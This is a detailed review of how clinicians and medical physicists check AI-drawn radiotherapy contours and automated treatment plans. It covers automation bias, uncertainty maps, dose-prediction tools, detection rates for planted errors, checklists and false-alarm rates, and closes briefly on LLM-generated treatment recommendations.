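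Rasmussen and colleagues did not include deliberately bad AI contours in their study. They acknowledge that nobody knows how wrong a contour has to be before clinicians notice and start again by hand, and they cannot say whether the benefit of avoiding outliers outweighs the risk from the software's own failures. They also tested only healthy organs, so their results may not apply to targets.

The wider literature mostly measures agreement between clinicians. In *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (2026), Darby, Kilgour and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that clinicians nearly always agreed more closely when they edited automatic contours than when they drew by hand. The benefit was most consistent for organs with clear edges, such as the lungs, heart and bladder, and two studies found little benefit for lymph nodes in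 the pelvis or breast. Darby and colleagues warn that better agreement may reflect a shared systematic error. Only one of the studies, by Arjmandi and colleagues, explicitly assessed automation bias. In several others, clinicians edited contours on scans they had outlined by hand no more than a month earlier, so memory may have made them look more consistent.

Supporters of AI contouring expect the problem to shrink as the software improves. In *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*, Kang, Korreman, Napolitano and Elguindi argue that clinicians need to edit less as models become more accurate. The Essen results give this some support, since a better starting contour led to a better final one. But clinicians would also edit less if they became less critical. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics,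 treats rising Dice scores together with falling editing time for the same model as a possible sign of automation bias.

### Showing reviewers where the software is unsure

One proposed remedy is to show clinicians which parts of a contour are least certain. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested this with four experienced oncologists in Sweden. The researchers trained ten versions of a neural network, each on a slightly different selection of earlier patients, and measured how much the ten disagreed at every point in the scan. A coloured map over the image showed the disagreement. The oncologists edited prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients without the map, then repeated the task with the map at least four weeks later.

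The map mainly led the oncologists to leave the apparently certain areas alone, although the researchers had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain ones. Where the ten versions agreed most closely, the oncologists changed half as much of the prostate CTV as before. Three of them also worked 14% to 33% faster. Their edits to the rectum contour showed no clear pattern.

The map changed how clinicians corrected contours, but the study cannot show whether it made the contours more accurate. Rogowski and colleagues compared the edited contours with the software's own and with each other, but not with an independent reference, so the edits that the oncologists skipped may or may not have been needed. The oncologists also always corrected the contours without the map first, so some of the change may be due to repeating the task.

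Treating low uncertainty as a sign of accuracy is also risky. All ten versions learned from contours drawn at the same hospital, so they could share an error and still agree. Rogowski and colleagues warn that the map could make clinicians overconfident if the training contours don't match local practice. One of their oncologists worried that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. The Royal College proposes showing uncertainty to reduce automation bias, but the Swedish results suggest that it could also increase reliance on the software.

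### Checking contours in practice

The Royal College tells reviewers that software makes different mistakes from people. An automatic contour often has a plausible shape and edges that are smooth in every direction, which can make an error hard to notice. The College's guidance lists the common types of error, and the table gives examples of each.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Confusion between areas of similar brightness | The contour takes in a neighbouring organ that contains air, such as the windpipe |
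| Wrong length | The contour covers only part of the spinal cord or oesophagus |
| Distortion by a tumour | A tumour in the chest has displaced the oesophagus |
| Metal in the body | A hip replacement or dental work disturbs the image |
| Unusual anatomy | The patient has a horseshoe kidney or has had part of the bowel removed |
| Processing fault | The contour has missing slices, holes or disconnected pieces |
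| Small structure | A slight deviation matters in the optic nerve or the cochlea of the inner ear |

Many of these errors are visible on the scan, but a smooth target edge several millimetres out of place, like those in Essen, is much harder to notice.

The Royal College advises departments to spend more time on cases where the software is known to perform badly, and to keep a list of its errors so that reviewers know what to look for. Reviewers should also use display settings suited to each organ. Lungs, for example, need a setting that separates them clearly from the airways and any tumour. Checklists can make the review more systematic and document that it took place. Departments can also compare the volume of each automatic contour with that of the approved version.

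If a contour needs extensive changes, the Royal College asks clinicians to consider whether redrawing it from scratch would be quicker. The evidence from Essen and Iran gives another reason to redraw, since a new outline doesn't carry over part of the old error. Redrawing every contour would take too much time, so it makes most sense for targets and organs with unclear edges.

Clinicians can only correct AI contours if they still know how to contour by hand. The Royal College regards reviewing as a separate skill that needs its own training, and suggests departments keep a collection of faulty automatic contours for new staff to practise on. It also says clinicians may need to contour some cases manually to maintain their skills. If they do this before seeing the software's version, they will also have an independent contour to compare it with.

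## Whether reviewers can tell which errors change the dose

The Royal College of Radiologists advises clinicians to edit a contour only if the change will affect the plan. To follow this advice, a clinician has to estimate how an error in the contour will change the dose, often before the plan exists. The size of the error is a poor guide, because the dose falls steeply in some parts of the body and hardly changes in others.

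### Small errors where the dose falls steeply

Suppose a patient with a brain tumour is due to receive 60 gray. The dose falls from 57 gray at the edge of the planning target volume (PTV) to 33 gray 10 mm further out, which is 2.4 gray per millimetre. Between 40 and 50 mm from the target, it falls only from 8 gray to 7, or 0.1 gray per millimetre. These figures are invented, but modern techniques do produce steep gradients around the target. If an organ's outline is out of place, the plan misstates the dose at the organ's edge by roughly:

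dose error ≈ dose gradient × contour error

A 2 mm error in the steep region makes the reported dose wrong by 4.8 gray, while a 10 mm error in the shallow region makes it wrong by 1 gray. The smaller error can also let a plan pass when it exceeds an organ's dose limit. If the limit is 42 gray and the organ's true edge receives 45, an outline drawn 2 mm too far from the target shows an edge dose of 40.2 gray.

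*3D Variation in delineation of head and neck organs at risk* cites an earlier study by Nelms and colleagues, which found that clinicians outlined these organs differently and that the differences affected the computed dose most where the dose gradient was steep.

The formula is based on a fixed dose, but planning software fits the dose to the contours, so a wrong contour can also move the dose. If the target outline bulges 2 mm towards an organ, the optimiser pushes the high dose closer to that organ. If an organ's outline omits a strip of tissue, the optimiser does not apply the organ's dose limit to that strip. The optimiser may also reduce target coverage slightly to keep an organ under its limit. To judge whether an error matters, a reviewer has to anticipate all of these effects.

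The Dice coefficient doesn't help reviewers tell which errors change the dose, because two outlines of a tumour can have the same score even if one extends towards the brainstem and the other into tissue that needs less protection.

### Stray regions in AI-drawn targets

AI software sometimes marks a small patch of healthy tissue as tumour, well away from the real one. Developers can program software to delete stray patches from an organ's outline because they know roughly where the organ should be and what shape it has. Deleting them from a tumour's outline is risky because a patch might be a real second tumour.

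Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, calculated how stray regions affect the treatment plan if nobody removes them. Using the scan of one patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, they added stray regions of different sizes, shapes and positions to the planning target volume (PTV). The planning software then made a new plan for each of 61 scenarios.

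The real target stayed well covered, and its D98% never changed by more than about 4%. The extra dose went mainly to healthy brain and to organs near the stray, especially those between it and the target. The effect generally grew with the size of the stray and its distance from the target. A stray across several slices of the scan also had more effect than one of similar size on a single slice.

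The optimiser did not treat strays smaller than about 10 cubic millimetres, probably because treating them would have made the rest of the plan too much worse. This offers little protection in practice, because the margin enlarges strays as well as tumours. With the 3 mm margin that Poel and colleagues used for AI-drawn targets, even a pinpoint would grow into a sphere of about 113 cubic millimetres. In the simulations, strays that the optimiser did treat received roughly 60% of the prescribed dose in one location and 80–90% in another.

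The researchers trained five versions of a neural network and combined them into a sixth by majority vote. They ran all six on scans of 20 patients. Of the 120 PTVs, 56 contained at least one stray. The strays averaged about one cubic centimetre and lay about 38 mm from the target. The combined version produced 16 strays across the 20 patients, compared with an average of 24 for the individual versions.

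Poel and colleagues then chose five PTVs with sizeable, distant strays and made two plans for each, one with the stray and one without. They adjusted the outline without the stray so that both outlines had the same Dice coefficient against an expert's target. In all five cases, removing the stray brought the dose closer to the expert's plan, and the share of points that matched within set tolerances improved by 10.5% on average. In two cases, the stray lay towards the base of the skull and raised the dose to many of the organs there.

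Five selected cases can't show how much strays raise the dose on average, and the networks were research models, not commercial products. Poel and colleagues expect a radiation oncologist to notice strays when inspecting the target, partly because the margin makes them bigger, but they didn't test this. Their expectation is plausible, though the physicists in the RPA's final hazard test all missed a visible gap in a target.

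### Seven specialists and 54 altered targets

Strays are easy to recognise as mistakes, but an edge that is slightly out of place is harder to judge. *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations* (Willmann, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested how well specialists judge such edges. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists looked at 54 altered target contours from 14 patients with glioblastoma and predicted whether each would make the dose to the organs at risk better, worse or no different. The researchers got the correct answers from standardised treatment plans.

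They measured how far the judges agreed with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the study, kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, which the researchers describe as weak to moderate agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two judges each call 60% of the changes worse and 40% no different, they would agree on 52% of them by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agreed on 70%, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

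The judges rated as worse 46% of the changes that made no difference, which is a specificity of 54% if a rating of "worse" counts as a flag. None rated any change as better, although four of the 54 improved the dose to the organs.

Their caution may be partly justified. A smaller target can lower the dose to nearby organs by leaving out part of the tumour, and a doctor would hesitate to call that an improvement. But the question was only about organ dose, so these answers count as mistakes even where the judge was right to dislike the contour.

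Specialists also disagree when they can see the dose. In *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022), three radiation oncologists reviewed head and neck plans and flagged organs that the plan could have spared better. In 83% of cases, only one of the three flagged the organ. Showing reviewers the dose would remove some guesswork, but they might still disagree about which doses are acceptable.

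### Software that predicts the dose

A dose-prediction model is a neural network trained on earlier patients' plans. It uses a scan and a set of contours to estimate the dose a finished plan would deliver. This takes seconds because the model doesn't calculate beam settings.

Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*, compared such a model with three radiation oncologists on 54 altered contours. The model was faster and more accurate at estimating when a change would make the dose worse. The survey of seven specialists grew out of this work, according to the researchers' project page, *Radiation Oncologists vs Deep Learning Dose Prediction*, so the two studies are not independent evidence that clinicians find the task difficult.

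The same research group then used a model to rank alternative contours for 13 glioblastoma patients by their likely effect on the dose (*AutoDoseRank*, Mercado, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). The model ranked them better than three of four radiation oncologists. The fourth, whom Mercado and colleagues call the most experienced and meticulous, slightly outperformed the model. With only four oncologists, this is only weak evidence that experience helps.

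*ASTRA* describes a method for mapping how much a small change at each point of a contour would alter the predicted dose. A clinician could use this map to focus corrections on the edges that affect the dose most. The uncertainty map that Rogowski and colleagues tested showed only where the software's outline was uncertain.

*A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (Poel, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed of these tools, which flags the organ contours a clinician needs to check. The tool compares each contour with one from a separate neural network and predicts the dose to the organ. It also enlarges and shrinks the contour to test how sensitive the dose is to an error. The researchers left out the reasons for each flag because a wrong explanation could bias the reviewer.

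They tested the tool on 507 organ contours from 30 patients, after altering expert contours by hand to imitate realistic errors. New plans based on the altered contours, together with measures of shape, showed that 180 contours needed review. The tool flagged 173 of these (96%) and missed seven, including an optic nerve and a cochlea. But it flagged 144 contours that didn't need review, giving it a specificity of 55%, close to the 54% in the survey. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey concerned targets, but the tool clearly doesn't solve the problem of false alarms.

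The high detection rate also depends on what Poel, Kamath and colleagues counted as needing review, and they acknowledge that their thresholds may appear arbitrary. All the patients came from one hospital and received the kind of treatment the dose model had been trained on. The tool also relies on a physician having already verified the target, so it wouldn't replace the check for stray regions.

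### What trial reviewers rejected

Clinical trials provide a larger test of whether reviewers object to errors that matter, although the contours come from hospitals and the trials don't aim to assess AI. Before hospitals could enrol patients in MIRAGE, a trial of a drug for glioblastoma, they had to draw contours and plan treatment for the same test patient. *Quality assurance in the randomized multicentre* (Willmann, Verhoeff and colleagues, 2025) analysed the submissions from 88 hospitals. The trial's reviewers found unacceptable variations in 70 of them (80%). They objected to target contours in 72% of submissions and to organ contours in 55%.

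The hospitals revised their work until it met the protocol. Willmann, Verhoeff and colleagues then compared the first and final versions. They measured the dose on reference contours so that a hospital's own outlines couldn't make its plan look better than it was. Doses to the organs did not change significantly and stayed within their limits. The researchers conclude that the variations may have had a negligible effect on toxicity.

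The corrections did improve coverage of the tumour, raising the average D98% of the clinical target volume (CTV) by 2.2 gray, or 4%. Organ dose alone would not show this benefit. This suggests that some of the target changes that specialists in the survey wrongly called worse for the organs may still have been bad for the patient.

The comparison used a single test patient, so the result depends on where that patient's tumour was. If the tumour had been closer to the brainstem, the same contouring errors might have changed the organ doses more.

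Whether a change in dose matters also depends on the standard the reviewer applies. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) simulated how different physicians' contouring habits would affect treatment after prostate surgery. The habits significantly affected organ doses, but all the doses stayed within their limits. A reviewer who checks only the limits would not care about these differences, even though they would matter to one who aims for the lowest possible dose. The simulation ran three neural networks in sequence, so their errors could have added up.

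In *De-escalating RTQA in glioblastoma trials*, De Pietro, Musekera Murerwa and colleagues (2026) later analysed 672 MIRAGE patients and found no link between departures from the protocol and survival or toxicity. About three quarters of the plans they analysed complied fully. They suggest that the deviations in the rest were too small to show an effect, and recommend more selective reviews that concentrate on dose measures.

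### Whether over-correction is the safer mistake

Reviewers who judge contours by appearance risk missing errors that change the dose and wasting time on ones that don't. They might overlook a 2 mm error beside the brainstem because it looks minor, then fix a ragged edge far from the target because it looks careless, even though it may hardly affect the plan.

There is a good case for accepting some unnecessary corrections, because an extra edit takes a few minutes, whereas a missed error can repeat at every session. The American Society for Radiation Oncology's *RO-ILS Case Study 10* cites trials in which differences in contours led to more toxicity and shorter survival. The MIRAGE corrections also show that an edit can improve treatment of the tumour even when it has no benefit for the organs.

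But the time spent on unnecessary corrections adds up. Suppose 10 contours in 100 contain an error that matters, and reviewers misjudge the other 90 as often as the specialists in the survey did. They would correct about 41 contours for no benefit, in departments that are already short of staff. Even reviewers who tend to overestimate harm could miss some of the 10 errors that matter, such as a small one in a steep dose gradient.

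Unneeded edits can also do harm. Enlarging a target to be safe exposes more healthy tissue to a high dose, and trimming it to protect an organ may cause the plan to miss part of the tumour. In online adaptive radiotherapy, even careful edits take time, and Conlin, Amjad and colleagues (2024) point out that contours in the abdomen become less reliable the longer staff spend editing them, because the patient's anatomy moves. For MRI-guided adaptive prostate treatment, *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of CTV contour adaptations by radiation therapists* reports that therapists' contour changes had minimal effects on the dose, so some last-minute refinement is probably unnecessary.

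Over-correction is therefore easier to defend when staff are checking a target days before treatment than when the patient is already on the table. A draft dose, which the RPA provides for simpler plans, can help reviewers decide where to be strict because it shows which edges lie in a steep dose gradient. However, the dose can look good even if the target is wrong.

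## Medical physicists' review of automated plans

A radiation oncologist has normally accepted the contours and dose before a plan reaches the medical physicist. Researchers have measured how often physicists catch errors at this stage, first in plans made by people and then in plans from the RPA.

### Plans made by people

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness of the physics plan review*, wrote six mock patient charts and planted 17 errors in them. They took the errors from incident reports in their own department and an international database, choosing those with the highest scores for frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, with at least six on each chart. The physicists had 113 chances in total to catch an error and succeeded in 67% of them (95%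 confidence interval 58–75%), though the rate varied widely between errors.

| Planted error | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre on the image used to position the patient | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
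| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

Every physicist compares the planned dose with the prescription, so they can see when the two differ. A plan made on the wrong CT scan may contain no such mismatch, because the contours, beams and dose can all agree with that scan. Physicists nearly always noticed a wrong isocentre on the positioning image but missed most of those in the planning system, which suggests that detection also depends on where an error appears.

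Gopan and colleagues included both simple and hidden errors and sorted them by how hard they were to detect. *Simulated Errors in Mock Radiotherapy Plans to Quantify the Effectiveness of the Physics Plan Review* (Gopan, Kalet and colleagues, 2016), an early analysis of the experiment, found that every physicist who could have noticed that a plan had failed its pre-treatment test did so, but fewer than 20% reported the error that had caused the failure. The failed test was easy to see, and having it to write down may have made the search for a cause seem less urgent.

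A larger but less controlled exercise produced a similar spread. *Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes an online workshop where more than 100 participants had 20 minutes for each of two cases, with planted errors such as an undocumented pacemaker and a badly drawn target. Detection rates ranged from 21% to 92%. Participants were somewhat better at finding the errors that the AAPM's Task Group 275 considers most important, but the correlation was weak (0.4).

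Physicists may catch fewer errors in everyday work than in a test. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes and incident reporting*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,599 incident reports from their own radiotherapy department in New York. Physicists there check each plan before and after the doctor reviews it. The first check caught 7 of the 22 poor-quality plans it should have stopped. The second caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 10 of 32 with incorrect beam settings. These rates could be too high, because incident reports omit errors that nobody noticed, or too low, because staff may not report errors that a physicist fixes.

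Software can find some of the errors that people miss. In *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool in external beam radiotherapy*, Semeniuk and Wroe (2026) ran a checking program on 159 plans that physicists had already approved, and it found errors in about 37% of them. Many of these errors were administrative. The most common kind involved the images used to position the patient, for example when staff had scheduled an extra type of scan that the doctor had not prescribed. Physicists might have noticed some of these errors and reasonably decided not to correct them.

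### Checklists for the RPA's plans

Nealon and colleagues ran a comparable test on automated plans. Eight physicists at MD Anderson each reviewed ten plans from the RPA for cancers of the cervix, chest wall, and head and neck. Five of the ten contained a planted error:

- treatment of the wrong side of the body
- an isocentre that the software had failed to identify
- dose that did not cover the target as intended
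- wrong normalisation, meaning that the whole dose was too high or too low
- a misplaced reference point, the mark that sets one edge of the treated area in some plans

The physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68%) using their usual review methods. The detection rate for plans made by people was almost the same (67%), although the errors were different and the match may be partly luck. The physicists had training videos that described the errors to expect and how to spot them, so a physicist new to the RPA might do worse.

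Two weeks later, the same physicists reviewed ten more plans with a similar mix of errors, this time using the 90-item checklist, and found 35 of 40 errors (88%). The checklist probably accounts for some of the improvement. Practice may also have helped, because each physicist had already read ten of the RPA's reports without the checklist, although Nealon and colleagues did not reveal the answers until both rounds were over.

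Most of the physicists complained that the checklist was too long and repeated checks they already did. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items, keeping the ones about the RPA's own failures, and tested it on 14 medical physics residents (trainees) from several American programmes. They randomly assigned each resident to work with or without it, so that practice could not favour the checklist. The six residents who used it found 21 of 30 errors (70%), and the eight without it found 21 of 40 (53%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Several residents in the checklist group had dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

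Nealon and colleagues report that residents found an average of 2.9 errors each without the checklist, but 21 errors among eight residents is an average of 2.6. The p-value fits 2.6 better, so the count of 21 is probably right.

Both comparisons favour the checklist. Each has a serious weakness, but the weaknesses are different, so it is reasonable to expect a checklist to help, though how much is uncertain. The physicists and residents also reported that the checklist did not make their reviews longer.

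### Which errors the checklist helped with

Physicists were worst at noticing wrong normalisation. Only 25% caught it without the checklist, compared with 75% with it. This seems to conflict with Gopan and colleagues' finding that 92% noticed a planned dose that differed from the prescribed one. A likely explanation is that normalisation changes every dose in the plan by the same factor. The high-dose region keeps its shape and still surrounds the target, so a reviewer who looks at the dose map without checking the numbers sees nothing odd. A checklist item for checking the numbers is a good remedy.

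The checklist helped residents less when finding the error required judgement. None of the eight residents without it noticed that the dose did not cover the clinical target volume (CTV) as intended, and only one of the six with it did. Among experienced physicists, the detection rate was 50% without the checklist and 100% with it. Nealon and colleagues attribute the residents' misses to inexperience, because the edges of a CTV that includes lymph node regions are hard to see on a scan.

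Both groups were best at finding the isocentre and reference-point errors, with or without the checklist. These errors are fairly specific to the RPA, so reviewers had little experience of them. Nealon and colleagues attribute the reviewers' success to the RPA's plan report, which displays both points clearly.

They also argue that the detection rates with the checklist, 88% and 70%, compare well with the 63% and 67% in earlier studies of physics review. But the reviewers in those studies did not have this checklist. Without it, the physicists did about as well as the earlier reviewers and the residents did worse.

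Training materials are unlikely to compensate if people don't use them. In the first study, only 60% of participants, and only 29% of the residents, had gone through all the videos and documents. The participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study of plan review.

### Why physicists missed a gap in the target

The same group tested three earlier checks in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. Participants believed they were evaluating how easy the RPA was to use, and nobody had told them to expect errors. These conditions are closer to ordinary work, where a reviewer has no particular reason to think the next plan is wrong.

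In one test, five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans with three planted errors, such as a scan that cut off part of the patient. Four caught all three. The fifth pointed them out aloud but then got distracted and approved every scan. An error can therefore reach the patient even after a reviewer notices it.

The contour check went much worse. Four physicists took part. The first reviewed ten sets of contours and found one of two planted errors, but the session exposed a software bug that made the RPA report the contours as unedited, although several slices were missing. The researchers fixed the bug and started again with five patients. They also dropped one of the planted errors, a target with one side missing, after hearing that physicists would leave the shape of a target to the doctor. The other three physicists therefore had only one error to find, the ten-slice gap in a cervical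 cancer target, and all three missed it.

The design of the task explains part of this. Before reviewing anything, each physicist had to upload a file of contours and match the name of every structure to the name the RPA used. Many came to see the whole step as something to complete so that planning could continue rather than as a safety check. The physicists also reviewed the contours in a PDF instead of their usual planning system, and said errors were easy to overlook in the PDF.

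Professional roles explain more of why the physicists missed the error. Several said that contouring was not part of their job and that they did not feel comfortable questioning the software or the doctor. Three people and one error are too few to estimate a miss rate, but these reasons would apply in many clinics. MD Anderson decided to remind oncologists to review the contours thoroughly before they approve the final plan, rather than rely on the physicists' review to catch contour errors.

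*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), the AAPM's minimum standard for plan review, supports the physicists' view of their role. It makes the radiation oncologist responsible for outlining the tumour and approving every contour. The oncologist may let the planner create the planning target volume (PTV), but must provide written instructions. A physicist who reads this could fairly assume that two other people have already considered the margin. With the RPA, however, software creates the PTV from a number on a form, so no planner has drawn it.

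### Twenty prostate plans

Court and colleagues tested what happens when that number is wrong. They used the RPA to plan treatment for 20 men, ten of them typical patients and ten from a public collection of scans with unusual anatomy. For five of the men, they deliberately entered wrong values on the service request.

| Patient | Prostate dose entered | Margin entered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 gray (wrong) | 3 mm (wrong) |
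| 10 | 60 gray | 3 mm (wrong) |
| 11 | 60 gray | 3 mm (wrong) |
| 13 | 66 gray (wrong) | Standard |
| 17 | 60 gray | 3 mm (wrong) |

Five physicists at MD Anderson, with three months to ten years of experience, used the RayStation planning system to review all 20 plans. They had each patient's prescription and the clinic's protocol, which included the correct margins, but not the service request. The researchers told them to assume that a doctor had already reviewed each plan. The researchers didn't give them a checklist or mention margins, because either might have revealed the purpose of the test.

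Three of the five physicists caught all four wrong margins. The other two made no comment about the margin in any plan, so they missed all four. The average detection rate was therefore 60%, although each physicist's own rate was either 100% or 0%. Experience made no apparent difference to detection.

The three physicists who checked margins also flagged many correct ones. Their specificity was 13%, 31% and 63%, which makes their perfect detection less impressive. The least specific physicist flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and a random choice of 18 would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time. The most specific physicist flagged ten. A random choice of ten would include all four only 4% of the time, so this physicist could probably tell wrong margins from correct ones to some extent.

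The physicists reviewed the plans attentively, commenting on the quality of contours, doses that exceeded limits, and a hip replacement that the dose calculation had not properly allowed for. Some seem to have been especially prone to overlooking margins, while others seem to have found them especially difficult.

*AAPM task group report 275.S* (Schofield, Conroy and colleagues, 2023) analysed an AAPM survey that 1,370 physicists in the United States and Canada answered in 2016. About three in five checked margins. About 23% used a mixture of personal and institutional checklists, so two physicists in the same clinic may check different things. Physicists checked contours less consistently if their clinic used a patient-record system that was more often separate from its planning system. Schofield and colleagues suggest that these physicists spend more time confirming that data transferred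 correctly. The RPA is another separate system, so it could add to that work.

### Why the wrong margins looked right

The plans with wrong margins underdosed the correct PTV for the seminal vesicles and lymph nodes as well as for the prostate. The table shows the median D98% for these plans.

| Target | Minimum required | Measured on the PTV in the plan | Measured on the correct PTV |
|---|---|---|---|
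| Prostate | 57.0 gray | 59.0 gray | 56.2 gray |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 gray | 46.2 gray | 43.6 gray |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 gray | 44.9 gray | 41.8 gray |

All three targets passed on the PTV in the plan, which was the only one the physicists could see.

The physicists had to find the error by measuring the gap between the CTV and the PTV, and two of them used the planning system's ruler. Measuring the gap this way is hard because a margin extends in three dimensions and a ruler measures along one line. Near the top and bottom of the prostate, the surface slants through the slices, so the gap on any single slice is wider than the true margin. Some of the structures were also very small.

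The third physicist who checked margins recreated them in RayStation and compared the result with the plan. This method is less reliable than it ought to be because the RPA creates its margins in a different planning system, Eclipse, and the two programs turn the same margin size into slightly different shapes. Court and colleagues think agreement to within 1 mm is a reasonable expectation, so a reviewer who expects an exact match may flag a correct PTV.

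### Labels and reference outlines

Court and colleagues tried two ways to make the margins easier to check. For patients 11 to 20, they added either "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each PTV. Anyone who read and believed these labels could have judged all ten plans correctly without measuring anything.

Court and colleagues conclude that the margin labels in the PTV names made no difference. The two physicists who ignored margins still missed the errors in patients 11 and 17, although the names showed the wrong margins. The other three wrongly flagged 13 of 24 correct margins, all of which had the standard label. They had flagged 18 of 24 in the first ten patients, but the labels may not explain the improvement, because the patients were different and the physicists had also had some practice. The researchers suspect that the physicists paid little attention to the labels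 because they didn't expect to find a margin in a name. The researchers had deliberately not pointed the labels out, partly because many users never read the instructions that would explain them.

They then asked the physicists to review the first ten patients again, with an extra outline drawn 5 mm outside each CTV as a visual guide. Specificity did not improve, again partly because the guide came from RayStation and the PTV from Eclipse. The choice of 5 mm may also have made the comparison harder. The correct prostate margin is 6 mm, or 4 mm towards the rectum, so a correct PTV lies 1 mm outside the guide on most sides and 1 mm inside it at the back. A PTV with an incorrect 3 mm margin lies 2 mm inside the guide everywhere. At the back, the right and wrong versions therefore differ by only 1 mm, about as much as the two programs' outlines might differ anyway.

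One physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them in this last round, after learning that they were an issue. This suggests that physicists can be prompted to check margins, but the results of the other three show that checking is not enough if the method can't distinguish correct margins from wrong ones.

### The figure for wrong prescriptions

The physicists did better with prescriptions, where they could compare the dose in the plan with the one on their instruction sheet. They never flagged a correct prescription. Court and colleagues report that the physicists detected 80% of the incorrect ones, and describe this as higher than most published rates for physics review.

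The 80% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The list of cases has one wrong prescription among the first ten patients and one among the second ten. Four physicists caught the first and three caught the second, for a total of seven out of ten, or 70%.

The text describing the results instead reports two wrong prescriptions among the second ten patients. If three physicists caught both, the total would be 10 out of 15 (67%). It would reach 12 out of 15 (80%), which would explain the published figure, only if the other two physicists each caught one. But a count of two contradicts the list of cases, which shows only patient 13 with a wrong prescription in that group.

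The true figure is therefore probably 70%, and either way it is based on very few observations. At 70%, the physicists did about as well as those in the earlier tests. The 70% is lower than the 92% that Gopan and colleagues found for a similar mismatch between planned and prescribed dose, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

### How many flags would be real

Four of the 20 plans in the test had a wrong margin. The most specific physicist flagged four wrong margins and six correct ones, so 40% of the flags were right. Wrong margins are much rarer in a clinic, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of the same physicist's flags there.

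Suppose that 1% of plans have a wrong margin. Of 1,000 plans, 10 are wrong and 990 are right. Each physicist in the test reviewed 16 plans with correct margins, and the most specific one flagged 6 of them, a false-alarm rate of 37.5%. At that rate, the physicist would flag about 371 of the 990 correct plans, as well as all 10 wrong ones:

share of flags that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 371) ≈ 2.6%

The table gives the same calculation for all three physicists who checked margins.

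| Correct plans flagged in the test | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 plans | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 13% | 866 | 1.1% |
| 11 of 16 | 31% | 681 | 1.4% |
| 6 of 16 | 63% | 371 | 2.6% |

Even the physicist with the highest specificity would raise about 38 flags for each real error. Somebody would have to investigate every flag, perhaps by asking the doctor or finding the original form, and staff at a busy clinic would be tempted to stop investigating them. The two physicists who never checked margins would cause none of this extra work, but they would let all 10 wrong plans through.

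A physicist who caught every wrong margin would need a specificity of about 99% for half of the flags to be real. The test's estimates are imprecise because they come from only 16 plans per physicist, but they are far below 99%. A specificity of 63% on 16 plans is compatible with a true value of up to about 82%, at which only about one flag in 19 would be real.

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often users of automated planning enter a wrong margin. Rates from conventional planning suggest that it could be too high. Siebert, Hirt and colleagues (2023), in *Errors detected during physics plan review for external beam radiotherapy treatment plans*, reported that one senior physicist at a German hospital found 110 errors in 1,056 plans over 14 months. Of these, 41 could have harmed the patient, or about four for every 100 plans. Nearly half of the 41 were the same error,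 a wrong machine angle for a positioning beam, so most other types of harmful error must have occurred in well under 1% of plans. The AAPM (2024) also notes, in its report on training with simulated errors, that a physicist may check several plans before encountering a significant problem.

Wrong margins were also rare in Riegel and colleagues' incident reports, appearing in fewer than 15 of nearly 1,600. They think staff corrected most of them in daily meetings about contours without reporting them as incidents. Court and colleagues' results suggest that some may have gone unreported because nobody noticed them. If the true rate of wrong margins were 0.1%, only about one in 375 flags from the physicist with the highest specificity would identify a real error.

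## Errors in treatment plans written by language models

A treatment plan from a large language model (LLM) makes claims about drugs, operations, tests and published evidence. The reviewer may need a different source to confirm each one, whereas a physicist can check a margin against a single rule.

### Seventy-five errors in ten plans

In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs summaries of 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil and prompted them to recommend treatment. The answers covered drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests. Some set-ups used a single model, while others used a team of AI agents that searched the medical literature, divided up the work and passed a draft to another agent for fact-checking.

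The researchers scored each plan against a list of criteria specific to the patient, worth between −10 and +10 points each:

score = points earned ÷ sum of all positive points

Suppose the criteria for one patient give 10 points for the right drug, 8 for a genetic test and 7 for radiotherapy, and subtract 5 for an operation she doesn't need. A plan with the drug, the test and the operation but no radiotherapy scores 13 out of 25, or 0.52. The best set-up, a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 0.594. An AI model wrote the criteria, based partly on what the patient's own doctors had decided, and an AI grader applied them, so a plan could lose points for a reasonable alternative to one clinic's practice.

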